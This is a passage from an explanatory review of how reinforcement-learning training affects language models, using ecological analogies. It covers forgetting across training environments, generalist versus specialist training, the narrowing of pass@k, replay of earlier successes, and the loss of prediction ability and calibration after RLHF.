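Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. The table below averages their results. The second column shows how much an agent's score in its first environment changed after it trained in another. The last column compares an agent's score in its second environment with the score of an agent trained only in that environment.

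| Environment | Average change after later training | Largest loss | When it came second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | −0.6 | −1.4, after search | −3.7 |
| Search | −0.9 | −3.2, after household | −4.1 |
| Crafting | −5.9 | −9.3, after search | −0.1 |
| Household | −3.2 | −6.4, after grid world | −0.1 |
| Grid world | +0.7 | −0.2, after crafting | −3.7 |

Agents lost only about 2 points on their first skill, on average. Grid-world training had greatly lowered the untrained model's shopping score, but it took only 0.1 off the score of an agent that had already learned to shop.

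In 15 of the 20 pairs, the agent ended up worse at the second skill than an agent trained on that skill alone, so Xi and colleagues are too generous when they also conclude that the second skill generally matches or exceeds that level. Most of the shortfalls were small, but an agent that learned household tasks first reached only 75.6 in the grid world, compared with 88.8 for an agent trained only there.

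They then trained agents in all five environments one after another, in several orders, and compared them with an agent trained on a random mixture of all five. The final results were close to those of the mixture and did not depend much on the order. The exceptions were household tasks and search, which the agents forgot more noticeably over the long sequences.

In ecological terms, training in sequence is coarse-grained and training on the mixture is fine-grained, so grain made little difference to the trained skills. Levins's model can explain this, because it predicts that a generalist does best with either grain when the trade-off between environments is weak. The agent that trained on shopping and then crafting scored 86.3 on shopping and 82.5 on crafting, far above the midpoints between the two specialists' scores, which are about 62 and 61. Such a weak trade-off is plausible here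 because the agent can tell from the commands and observations which environment it is in.

Each agent spent one long stretch in each environment and never returned to it, so these experiments do not test the effect of repeated change. Biologists usually mean repeated change when they say, as *When local isn't best* does, that variation over time favours generalists.

The order of training affected scores in environments the agents had not trained in. An agent trained on search and then the grid world scored 25.0 on crafting and 14.1 on household tasks, well below the untrained model. An agent trained in the reverse order scored 40.6 and 24.1. Xi and colleagues suggest that starting with the grid world, which gives more feedback, creates a useful progression from easy to hard. But on shopping, the agent trained on search first did better, scoring 44.4 compared with 33.7.

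The 20 pairs give 60 scores in environments that the agent had not trained in, and 20 of these are below the untrained model's. In one of the worst cases, household training followed by shopping lowered the grid-world score from the untrained model's 67.0 to 49.7. The agents therefore retained skills learned by reward better than abilities that no stage of the training had used, which fits the prediction about unused abilities.

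### How the trained agents fail

To find out why agents failed, Xi and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5-mini, sort the failed attempts into eight types. Overconfidence, in which an agent decides without checking that it has found the answer or finished a step, accounted for more than 10% of failures in every setting. In search, guessing or making up an answer instead of looking it up accounted for 23.8% of failures among agents trained on search and 21.2% among agents trained elsewhere. In shopping, losing track of what they had already done accounted for 21.9% of failures among agents from other environments, compared with 4.3% among agents trained on shopping.

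These figures compare trained agents only with one another, so they don't show whether training makes agents overconfident, as Xi and colleagues suggest. The same faults may have been just as common before RL, and Chen and Chen's results give some reason to suspect this. When they replaced the report of a successful action with "Nothing happens.", the trained 7B agent almost always carried on as if the action had worked, with a response of 0.03 on their scale. The untrained model's response was 0.01, so RL had failed to correct this fault but had not caused it.

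There is better evidence that training makes agents harder to dissuade from their first choice of action. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced an agent's written reasoning with reasoning that supported a different action. As training went on, agents became more likely to keep the action they would have chosen from the prompt alone. Most of these agents were trained with SFT, but RL produced similar trends. This helps when the first choice is right, as it more often was later in training, but it also makes a wrong first choice harder to correct.

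Xi and colleagues' results come from two small models of one family, trained with one RL method and mostly default settings. Larger models or longer training might give different results. The environments are simple, with few commands and short tasks. The grid-world test has only 90 tasks and the crafting test 100, so differences of a few points may be chance. The tests covered only the five environments, so an agent could have lost knowledge of medicine or history without any effect on its scores.

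## One training environment or many

The agents that Xi and colleagues trained in one environment gained little in the other four. A developer could instead spread the same amount of training over many environments. If the prediction about mixing is right, the resulting model should keep more of its other abilities but lose a little peak skill.

### Hundreds of levels of one game

RL researchers studied this question before anyone trained language models this way. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents from scratch on CoinRun, a platform game, and on Procgen, a set of 16 games. A program generates the games' levels, so researchers can train an agent on a fixed number of levels and then test it on new ones. The agents had to train on hundreds to thousands of levels before they played new ones well.

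Procgen's standard set-up provides 200 training levels. In *Improving Policy Optimization with Generalist-Specialist Learning*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 1,024 levels of the seven games they found hardest, then tested the agents on 1,000 new levels. The agents scored between 92% and 100% as high on the new levels as on the training levels. So with about a thousand training levels, the agents largely no longer relied on the details of particular levels, but they had stopped improving well short of the best possible play.

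Jia and colleagues tested whether variety itself was holding the agents back by dividing 256 levels of two games among different numbers of agents. The splits ranged from a single generalist that trained on all 256 levels for 200 million steps to 64 specialists that each trained on four levels for about 3 million steps. The generalist improved faster at first, but the specialists ended with higher scores on their own levels. The comparison covers only the training levels, and an agent that has seen four levels would probably do badly on a new one.

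This looks like a trade-off between breadth and peak skill, but a further experiment suggests that the generalist was merely slow to learn. Jia and colleagues trained a generalist on 1,024 levels until it stopped improving. They made 75 copies of it, trained each copy on four of the 300 levels where the generalist did worst, and recorded the copies' play. They then resumed the generalist's training in one of two ways. It either imitated the recordings, or it continued with RL plus an extra term that made the recorded moves more probable. These are the scores in BigFish, one of the seven games:

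| Generalist | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 24.6 | 24.3 |
| With imitation of the specialists | 25.3 | 22.1 |
| With RL and the specialists' recordings | 31.1 | 30.0 |

One network could therefore play the whole set of levels much better than the first generalist did, so the first generalist had plateaued below a single network's capacity. The yeast that alternated between copper and clean medium may have fallen short for a similar reason.

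Jia and colleagues illustrate one cause of such a plateau with a small maze. A corridor leads to a fork with five possible goals, and the agent receives a number indicating which one to reach. The number makes no difference in the corridor, so the agent learns to ignore it and heads for the middle goal every time it reaches the fork. In ecological terms, the agent fails to develop plasticity because it has not learned to use the cue. A pretrained language model already responds to differences between prompts, so this particular problem should be less severe for it.

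### The same number of problems from one environment or four

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, compared one environment with several at a fixed budget. They used four environments, all concerned with short computer programs:

- induction, in which the model writes a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs
- deduction, in which it predicts a program's output
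- abduction, in which it finds an input that leads to a given output
- fuzzing, in which it finds an input that makes a program fail a test

The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 induction problems and another on 5,000 problems from each environment. They then tested both on programming problems, which most resemble induction, and on two sets of mathematics problems.

The copy trained in four environments did clearly better at mathematics. In programming, it was slightly less likely to succeed on the first attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. Sancaktar and colleagues plot these results as curves and describe the differences in words, without giving exact figures. The direction of the differences fits the prediction about mixing.

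In programming, the copy trained on induction alone also improved mostly on easy problems and got worse on medium ones. The copy trained in four environments did not show this kind of narrowing.

The advantage in mathematics might come from one of the added environments rather than from variety itself. Predicting a program's output means working through a calculation, which is closer to solving a mathematics problem than writing a program is. A copy trained on 20,000 deduction problems would help separate these explanations, but the experiment compared only the mixture with induction.

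Other runs suggest that adding more problems of the same kind helps less than adding new kinds. Increasing the number of real programming-contest problems from 25,000 to 81,000 brought little further improvement. Supplementing the original 25,000 with 20,000 induction problems based on random pieces of code improved the same model's programming, but its mathematics scores stayed level or fell slightly.

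Mixing levels of difficulty was also less useful than mixing environments. When Sancaktar and colleagues sampled easy, medium and hard problems evenly, the easy ones dominated the results. Training only on medium problems worked better for medium and hard programming tests than training only on easy problems. The model learned slowly when trained only on hard problems because it rarely earned a reward.

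### Large training runs and a counterexample

Developers of large models now train in many environments at once. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion weights that learned in 21 environments, including mathematics, programming, science, safety, puzzles and the use of software tools. Each update used 256 prompts from the mixture, with 16 answers to each. NVIDIA reports stable gains from training in all of them at once, "whereas single-environment training leads to severe regressions on other benchmarks".

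This is the most direct support from a large developer for the worry about narrow training, but it is hard to weigh because NVIDIA gives no figures and does not name the environments or benchmarks involved. NVIDIA also says in the same report that SFT on long agent tasks often harms performance in other domains and that RL largely avoids this. This and the first statement could both be true if the regressions occurred only in some environments or only after long training, but we can't tell without the scores.

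*LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Meituan, a Chinese delivery and technology company, trained a model with 560 billion weights in a much larger set of environments, more than 10,000 from over 20 domains. Meituan tried to give every domain a similar share of the training and to prevent a few domains from filling a batch. Attempts in some domains take much longer, so it started extra attempts there to keep the fast domains from crowding them out.

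If each training domain is a habitat, the developer decides how common each one is, and balancing them keeps any from becoming too rare to matter. Meituan gives a more practical reason for balancing them, which is to keep training stable.

A smaller project found no such losses after RL on a single application. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, trained Ling-3.0-Flash, a model with 124 billion weights, to write interactive web applications. They began with SFT and continued with RL, which raised the pass rate on their main test from 26.9% to 41.3%. They also tested the model on five other abilities before and after the RL stage:

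| Test | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Editing code in several languages | 25.8 | 28.0 |
| Following instructions over several turns | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| Reasoning about long documents | 49.2 | 51.4 |
| Reliability of knowledge | 18.7 | 20.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 82.1 | 82.4 |

None of these scores fell, and the gain in mathematics is negligible. However, the first column describes the model after SFT on web applications, not the original model. If SFT lowered some of these scores, RL may have recovered only part of that loss.

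Web applications are also a fairly broad subject. The test includes games, scientific demonstrations, visualisations and everyday tools, and every request requires the model to follow instructions and write code. The training therefore exercised several of the abilities in the table. The only clear decline was within the trained task, where the pass rate for tools fell from 31.6% to 24.1% while the other five categories improved.

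### Number, difference and composition

The number of environments in a training run can be a poor guide to its variety. Meituan built its 10,000 environments from collections of simulated software tools, with one collection for each domain. Each collection contains more than 60 tools, and each environment uses at least 20 of them with a suitable database, so many environments must share tools and rules. Sancaktar and colleagues used only four environments, but each required the model to do something different with a program.

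In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) directly varied the number of training environments. They built 300 small reasoning environments, each a program that generates inputs, presents a problem and checks the answer. Their method, RACES, joins environments when one's output has the right form to be another's input. For example, sorting a list could be followed by adding up every second number in it.

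RACES presents the joined tasks in several ways. The model may have to carry out the steps in order and report each result, or solve several unrelated tasks in one answer. Or it may receive the starting point, the final result and a shuffled list of steps, and have to work out the order. The hardest version adds steps that do not belong.

The table gives the average score of Qwen3-4B on tests of programming, logic, mathematics, long documents and following instructions. It averaged 49.2 before training. All four versions were trained on the same number of problems.

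| How the model met the tasks | 50 environments | 300 environments |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| Joined together | 50.8 | 51.9 |

Increasing the number of environments from 50 to 300 added only 0.2 points when the model trained on them one at a time, and 1.1 points when they were joined. Training on 50 joined environments worked slightly better than training on all 300 separately. In two models with 14 billion weights, joining the tasks raised the average score by 1.0 and 2.5 points over separate training. One of these models lost 1.3 points on instruction following when it trained on separate tasks but gained 4.0 when it trained on joined ones.

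The comparison favours RACES in one respect, because each joined problem used to train the 14-billion-weight models contained between two and twelve tasks, so the same number of problems gave the model more tasks to practise. Some of the advantage may come from this extra practice, but the training curves still point to a real difference in what the models learned. When trained on separate tasks, the 4-billion-weight model earned higher rewards, but its test scores soon levelled off at about 50.5. When trained on joined tasks, its reward grew more slowly, but its test scores kept rising until the end of the run. A model can therefore earn high rewards because its training tasks are easy, without improving much at anything else.

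Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossEnv*, applied a similar idea to agents that use online services. In one of their tasks, the agent books a flight and a hotel, then has to use the arrival time and the hotel's location to choose a suitable restaurant through another service. Starting from a Qwen3-8B model already trained by SFT on simple tasks, they used RL to train one copy on tasks that each used a single service and another on tasks that linked several.

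| Percentage of successes | Original model | After SFT | RL, single service | RL, linked services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 11.5 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 11.5 |
| Planning purchases | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| General assistance | 14.4 | 16.9 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| Reusing an earlier result correctly | 6.7 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 11.7 |

The last row is the most relevant to the prediction about unused abilities. Tasks within one service gave the agent less reason to carry information between services, and its success rate at reusing earlier results fell from 8.3% to 1.7%. The evidence is thin, because these percentages are consistent with a sample of 60 cases, in which successes would have fallen from five to one. In customer service, the linked tasks also only restored the original model's score, which SFT had lowered.

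Variation can also come from conditions inside an environment. Meituan trained one version of its model with clear instructions and reliable tools, and another with ambiguous instructions from users and tools that sometimes failed or returned incomplete results. It introduced these faults gradually and kept every task solvable. It then tested both versions with and without faults on VitaBench, a set of tasks such as arranging deliveries and travel.

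| Training | Normal test | Test with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| RL without faults | 28.6 | 13.3 |
| RL with faults | 29.3 | 20.5 |

This is good evidence for the prediction about constant environments, at least in its weaker form. RL under constant conditions did not reduce the model's ability to cope with faults, but it improved that ability much less than varied training did. Varied training did not reduce the model's performance in normal conditions. A second benchmark showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

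### Training in stages and merging specialists

Some developers train a model in one domain after another. After the main run with 21 environments, NVIDIA trained its model with RL on software engineering, and then with RL based on human preferences. It separated software engineering because those attempts take far longer than the others and would have held up the mixed run. Training in sequence works only if later stages do little damage to earlier skills, so it relies on weak trade-offs between domains or on short stages.

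Experiments that trained agents in stages give some reason for confidence. Xi and colleagues found only small average losses when their agents moved from one environment to another. Yu and colleagues trained their agents first on two linked services, then on more services, and then on tasks that also involved a user. Some scores fell slightly in later stages, but the agents kept most of their earlier gains. These stages were a mild test of forgetting, however, because the later tasks still used the earlier skills.

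Yu and colleagues also compared training in stages with training on a mixture of the same tasks. With similar amounts of compute, the agent trained in stages did better at every level of difficulty. But it also completed more attempts, probably because its early tasks were short, and the two runs used different batch settings. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of task order alone.

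The order of training stages can matter when a later stage is too easy. In one of Sancaktar and colleagues' runs, the model trained on medium programming problems and then on easier ones. After the switch, its scores on medium and hard problems stopped improving and in some cases declined slightly.

Mixing tasks does not always lower performance in a way that training in stages could avoid. In *Learn from Move*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to control a computer with a mouse. Its training included two versions of a task in which it rotates part of an image until it lines up with the rest. The agent trained on both versions did better than a specialist on the first and equalled a specialist on the second. Its success rates were still low, at 27.3% and 11.3%, so it may have been too far from its best possible performance for a trade-off to appear.

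Another approach is to train a separate expert model for each domain and then merge the experts into a single general model. Meituan merged its experts partly by combining the models themselves and partly through their data. This approach makes sense if the main difficulty is learning everything at once. If the tasks still conflicted at the edge of the fitness set, the merged model would have to perform worse than some of its experts in their own domains.

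The results from games support the more optimistic possibility. Using the specialists' recordings improved Jia and colleagues' generalist in all seven Procgen games, on both old and new levels. The same method raised a simulated robot arm's success rate from 58% to 78% across ten tasks and from 31% to 44% across fifty. But how the specialists were combined mattered a great deal. Plain imitation lowered the generalist's BigFish score on new levels from 24.3 to 22.1, possibly because the specialists acted differently from one another in similar situations.

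For language models, the decisive test would be to compare a merged model with each of its experts in that expert's domain, and with a single model trained on all the domains together using the same total compute. If the merged model matched its experts, that would show that the skills can coexist in one network. If it also outperformed the model trained on all the domains, the likely reason would be that merging avoids interference during training.

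## Solutions lost within the training task

A model can also lose solutions to the kind of problem it is training on while its average score on those problems keeps rising. Researchers look for these losses with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$, and its pass@k on a test is the average over all the problems.

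Suppose one model solves every problem in 10% of its attempts, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest:

| Attempts per problem (k) | 10% on every problem | Half always, half never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 50% |

The second model is the better choice for someone who asks each question once, but the first is better for someone who can run 64 attempts and check the answers automatically. The first model also has more left to learn from RL, because it solves every problem some of the time.

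### Does RL add solutions or remove them?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RL-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts.

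They also followed a single model, Qwen2.5-7B, through GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems. These are its scores on other problems from the same collection:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The same thing happened on the training problems themselves, where pass@1 rose from 9.9 to 42.5 and pass@256 fell from 67.2 to 64.3.

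Given many attempts, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, another RL version could no longer solve four that its starting model could, and it solved one that the starting model could not.

To check whether a model with hundreds of attempts might simply guess the right number, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. For five of the six problems they could judge, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. Programming tests are also very hard to pass by luck. Making the RL model's sampling as random as the base model's closed only part of the gap, so the RL model's more uniform output doesn't fully explain it. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made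 pass@128 much lower. The limits of that penalty might explain why it didn't help, but not why it lowered pass@128.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL makes a model better at finding solutions it already had, and that the base model sets the limit on what it can solve. *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, reached the opposite conclusion after longer training on more varied tasks. According to Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, the ProRL model's range grew in less familiar domains, where the base model had struggled at first. (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, meaning that a program checks the answers.)

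### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Several experiments have since found gains and losses in the same training run. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number became unsolvable. Much of the loss came after the useful learning had ended. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6.

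Failure in 256 attempts doesn't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail all 256 about 60% of the time. If problems are picked because the base model failed them, scores on those problems can only stay the same or rise, so some apparent gains are due to chance.

The losses are easier to explain. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, locates them in problems that the base model solves rarely but often enough for repeated sampling to succeed. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, and for these problems most groups are:

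| Chance that one answer is correct | Chance that all eight are wrong |
|---|---|
| 10% | 43.0% |
| 5% | 66.3% |
| 1% | 92.3% |
| 0.2% | 98.4% |

Updates from easier problems keep changing the shared weights, so a rare solution may become too improbable to sample before training reinforces it. When Zhou kept the model close to its original answers only on such problems, both pass@1 and coverage (pass@k at large k) improved over ordinary GRPO.

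The choice of problems matters for the same reason. Nguyen and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on easy problems, hard ones or the full set, and measured pass@128 on three mathematics benchmarks:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

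Training on hard problems preserved the model's range much better than training on easy ones, although it extended that range by at most about a point. With four times as much training on hard problems, pass@128 fell overall but kept rising on problems the base model had never solved. Training on the full set did not produce the same rise, so chance alone doesn't explain it. Nguyen and colleagues use this result to reconcile the two sides. They argue that a base model already solves many mathematics problems and so has a lot to forget, whereas in an unfamiliar domain it has little to forget and its score mostly reflects new solutions.

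Others have extended a model's range by changing the training:

- Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models a few worked solutions from a teacher to problems at the edge of their ability, then continued with RL. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models', while plain RL changed it by −0.5. The teacher supplied new information, so this doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who had themselves found that imitating a stronger model raises pass@k even when k is large.
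- Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. With an all-or-nothing reward, a model that began with a 3.5% chance of success learned the task, and a smaller one that began at 0.5% did not. They report that a reward for partial progress can teach behaviour that starts with a negligible probability.
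- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After SFT on the same questions, RL improved only the chance of success with few attempts.

The sceptical view still has support. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL improves arithmetic by changing which outputs a model is likely to produce, without changing its internal representations of reasoning errors. But the claim that the base model sets a fixed limit now looks too strong, because RL can add solutions. With an all-or-nothing reward on familiar mathematics, however, it often loses more solutions than it adds.

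### Forgetting on a fixed set of problems

Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, studied how these losses arise when the developer changes nothing. Their training draws problems at random from a fixed list, but the model's own progress determines which of them produce an update. This follows from the rule that learning speed equals the variance of the reward.

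For example, a list might contain equal numbers of two kinds of problem, A and B, and the model might answer each problem eight times. A problem gives a training signal only if its eight answers include both right and wrong ones.

| Stage | Success on A | Groups on A with a signal | Success on B | Groups on B with a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 99% | 1% | 8% |
| Late | 99% | 8% | 20% | 83% |

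Early in training, 93% of the groups that produce an update come from A. Later, 92% come from B, although the list is still half A and half B. The answers also change, because training reinforces only the methods the model currently uses.

Some of this forgetting corrects itself. If the success rate on A drops from 99% to 90%, more than half of the groups on A give a signal again, and training pushes the score back up. But if the success rate on a problem falls close to zero, the signal disappears, and the model can recover only through what it learns from other problems.

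To measure the damage, Shen and colleagues compare three values for each problem: the success rate before training, the best rate at any checkpoint so far, and the current rate. The attained gain is the best minus the first, and the unrecovered loss is the best minus the current one. If a model goes from 20% to 90% on a problem and then falls to 60%, it has an attained gain of 70 points and an unrecovered loss of 30. Averaged over all problems,

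$$\text{net gain in pass@1}=\text{attained gain}-\text{unrecovered loss}$$

Picking the best of several noisy measurements exaggerates both terms. To check for this, the researchers chose the best checkpoint using half of the sampled answers and measured its success rate on the other half.

Their main experiment isolates the effect of order. They saved the successful answers that contributed to a GRPO run, then trained two fresh copies of the starting model to imitate them. One copy saw the answers in the order in which the RL run had produced them, and the other saw the same answers shuffled. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B in mathematics:

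| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 63.6 | | |
| Original order | 23.2 | 51.9 | 15.6 | 7.9 |
| Shuffled | 26.0 | 59.4 | 14.0 | 3.6 |

The copy trained in the original order reached higher peaks but kept less of what it had gained. In all six combinations of model and task, the original order caused the larger unrecovered loss, and in five it also gave the lower pass@64. In the sixth, which used logic puzzles about who is lying (Knights and Knaves), the two orders had nearly equal pass@64. Order doesn't fully explain the loss in mathematics, where the shuffled copy still ended 4.2 points below the untrained model at pass@64.

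Shuffling mixes both the problems and the styles of answer, so the comparison doesn't show which shift causes the harm. A second version added the answers from groups that were entirely correct, so problems stayed in the data after the model had mastered them. The difference in mathematics was just as large, with a pass@64 of 52.3 in the original order and 60.4 when shuffled. Forgetting can therefore occur even when mastered problems stay in training.

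### Replaying earlier successes

A developer can't shuffle answers that the model has not produced yet, but can store its successful answers and mix them into later training. Shen and colleagues added a small imitation term to each GRPO update to raise the probability of stored correct answers. They replayed problems with low recent success rates more often, and lowered a problem's priority just after replaying it. The table gives five of their eight comparisons, with pass@1 before the slash and pass@64 after it.

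| Model and task | Before RL | RL | RL with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 15.5 / 63.6 | 23.1 / 54.0 | 25.5 / 62.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 23.7 / 77.3 | 34.4 / 68.8 | 41.3 / 75.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, programming | 23.8 / 80.8 | 60.5 / 69.8 | 59.6 / 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Knights and Knaves | 6.5 / 76.4 | 93.4 / 98.0 | 96.6 / 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, letter arithmetic | 0.4 / 22.4 | 31.8 / 31.8 | 58.6 / 59.4 |

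Replay raised pass@64 in all eight comparisons and pass@1 in seven. For Qwen3-8B, it cut the unrecovered loss from 17.5 points to 4.5. But in all six mathematics and programming comparisons, pass@64 remained slightly below the untrained model's. Replay prevented most of the narrowing on these tasks but did not extend the model's range. On the two kinds of puzzle, even ordinary RL extended that range, which fits Nguyen and colleagues' explanation.

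The letter-arithmetic puzzles, in which each letter stands for a digit, show how forgetting can stop learning. After ordinary RL, the model scored 31.8 whether it had one attempt or 64, so it solved each puzzle either every time or never. Nearly every group of answers was then all right or all wrong, and training had largely stalled within 150 steps. With replay, training continued, and the model solved almost twice as many puzzles.

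Yet the unrecovered loss in the stalled run was only 0.2 points, lower than the 1.7 points with replay. The measure is insensitive to rare solutions. If a problem's success rate falls from 1% to zero, the unrecovered loss rises by one point, but that problem's pass@64 falls by 47 points.

A KL penalty worked less well than replay in mathematics. It limited what the model learned and still left more unrecovered loss. A penalty tied to the original model also can't protect solutions that the model discovered during RL. ProRL addressed this by periodically replacing the reference model with a newer one. At high learning rates, ordinary RL collapsed and the penalty did not reliably prevent it, while training with replay remained stable.

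These experiments used models with at most 8 billion weights, and a larger network might have less interference between problems. Replay also gives the model extra practice on difficult problems, so some of its benefit may come from that practice rather than from undoing the effect of order.

### A habitat that changes with the learner

Levins's model takes the habitat as given, but Lenski's bacteria made theirs more varied by excreting acetate. RL can make a model's habitat less varied. The list of problems stays the same, but the model effectively trains only on problems it sometimes solves, using solutions it still produces. When a solution becomes too rare to sample, it drops out of training, and the reward can no longer preserve it.

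This complicates the prediction that a constant training environment causes greater losses, since what the model learns from can change even when the developer keeps the problems and scoring the same. Training on a random mixture of problems is also partly coarse-grained, despite looking fine-grained, if the useful problems come in long successive phases. Replay makes it finer again.

Training in sequence does not always cause large losses. Xi and colleagues' agents did about as well with it as with a mixture. Those agents learned from their own answers at every stage, whereas the copies in the ordering experiment imitated stored answers, which often causes more forgetting. Xi and colleagues also reported scores averaged over eight attempts, which could have stayed level even if rare solutions disappeared.

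## Prediction and calibration after reward training

When rare solutions disappear from a model's answers, its predictions change too, because a language model uses the same probabilities to write and to predict. Pretraining penalizes a model whenever it gives too little probability to something people write, but a reward for good answers includes no such penalty. A model could therefore get better at answering while getting worse at predicting text, or at judging how likely its own answers are to be right.

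### Predicting other people's text

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, looked for this loss in chat models that developers had tuned on human preferences, a process called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They compared two base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with chat models built from them: Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2 from the first, and an RLHF version of OLMo from the second. Their measure was perplexity, which is the exponential of the average prediction error per token:

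$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10, the same as guessing uniformly among ten options.

The test texts came from nine collections. Three were typical pretraining material (Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers), two were news stories and papers published after the models were built, one held instructions with answers, and three held conversations with chat assistants. The chat models had consistently higher perplexity than their base models. We would expect this on web pages, since the chat models were no longer being trained to imitate them. Their worse results on the conversations are more surprising, because conversations resemble the text they now produce.

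A chat model's higher perplexity might only reflect overconfidence. The model could still rank the possible next words correctly but exaggerate the differences in their probabilities. Li and colleagues therefore ran a test that depends only on the ranking. The model predicts the last word of a story passage, and its score is the number of wrong words it ranks above the right one.

| Llama 2 model | Last word exactly right | Wrong words ranked higher, on average |
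|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 68.4% | 7.6 |
| 7B, chat | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| 70B, base | 67.6% | 6.2 |
| 70B, chat | 66.5% | 8.6 |

The ranking of candidate words had therefore got worse as well. In the larger model, the first guess was almost as accurate as before, and the decline was probably concentrated in passages where the correct word was never ranked first.

Li and colleagues also tried to undo the loss by training both kinds of model further on text from the same collections, but the chat models still did worse. They claim only that the ability is not trivial to recover. That claim fits the evidence, because a model that starts behind may need more training to catch up.

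Their explanation is that an agent has to make its own future predictable. If a model has a 1% chance at each token of writing something that derails the answer, its chance of avoiding this over 300 tokens is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. A model that has to produce long, coherent answers therefore does better if it puts nearly all its probability on continuations it can handle. A good predictor of human text instead has to keep as much uncertainty as the text has.

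The chat models' own writing fits this account. On text they had generated themselves, they gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. Li and colleagues also sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, with settings that made the two kinds of model about equally varied in their short phrases. On average, a quarter of the chat model's answers to a prompt still shared a run of 25 tokens, about a sentence. These shared passages appeared in the same order from one answer to the next. The base model's internal activity predicted the chat model's writing better than the chat model's activity predicted the base model's writing, which suggests that the chat model had kept part of the base model's range. Similarly, Yue and colleagues found that the RL version of a model solved a subset of the competition problems its base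 model could solve.

Li and colleagues go further and argue that a model of fixed size must trade off acting against predicting, and that better training methods could shrink this trade-off but never remove it. They argue this partly because prompts rarely specify fully what the user wants. That explains well why a base model makes a poor assistant, but it is a less convincing reason why an assistant must be a poor predictor. The opening paragraphs of a news story are a clear cue that more of the story follows, and a model with enough plasticity could respond by predicting as its base model would. However, nothing in chat training rewards it for doing so.

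We also can't tell from this comparison how much of the loss came from reward training, because it compares the base model with the finished chat model, and developers normally run SFT between the two. SFT disturbed the models much more than RL did in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, so it could account for a large part of the loss. Llama 2 and OLMo are also old by now, and the result may not carry over to models whose later training consists mostly of RL on checkable problems.

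### Stated confidence

A model can also make predictions about itself. If it attaches a probability to each answer, we can check whether the answers it calls 70% likely are right 70% of the time. A model that passes this check at every level is calibrated. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

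$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\big|$$

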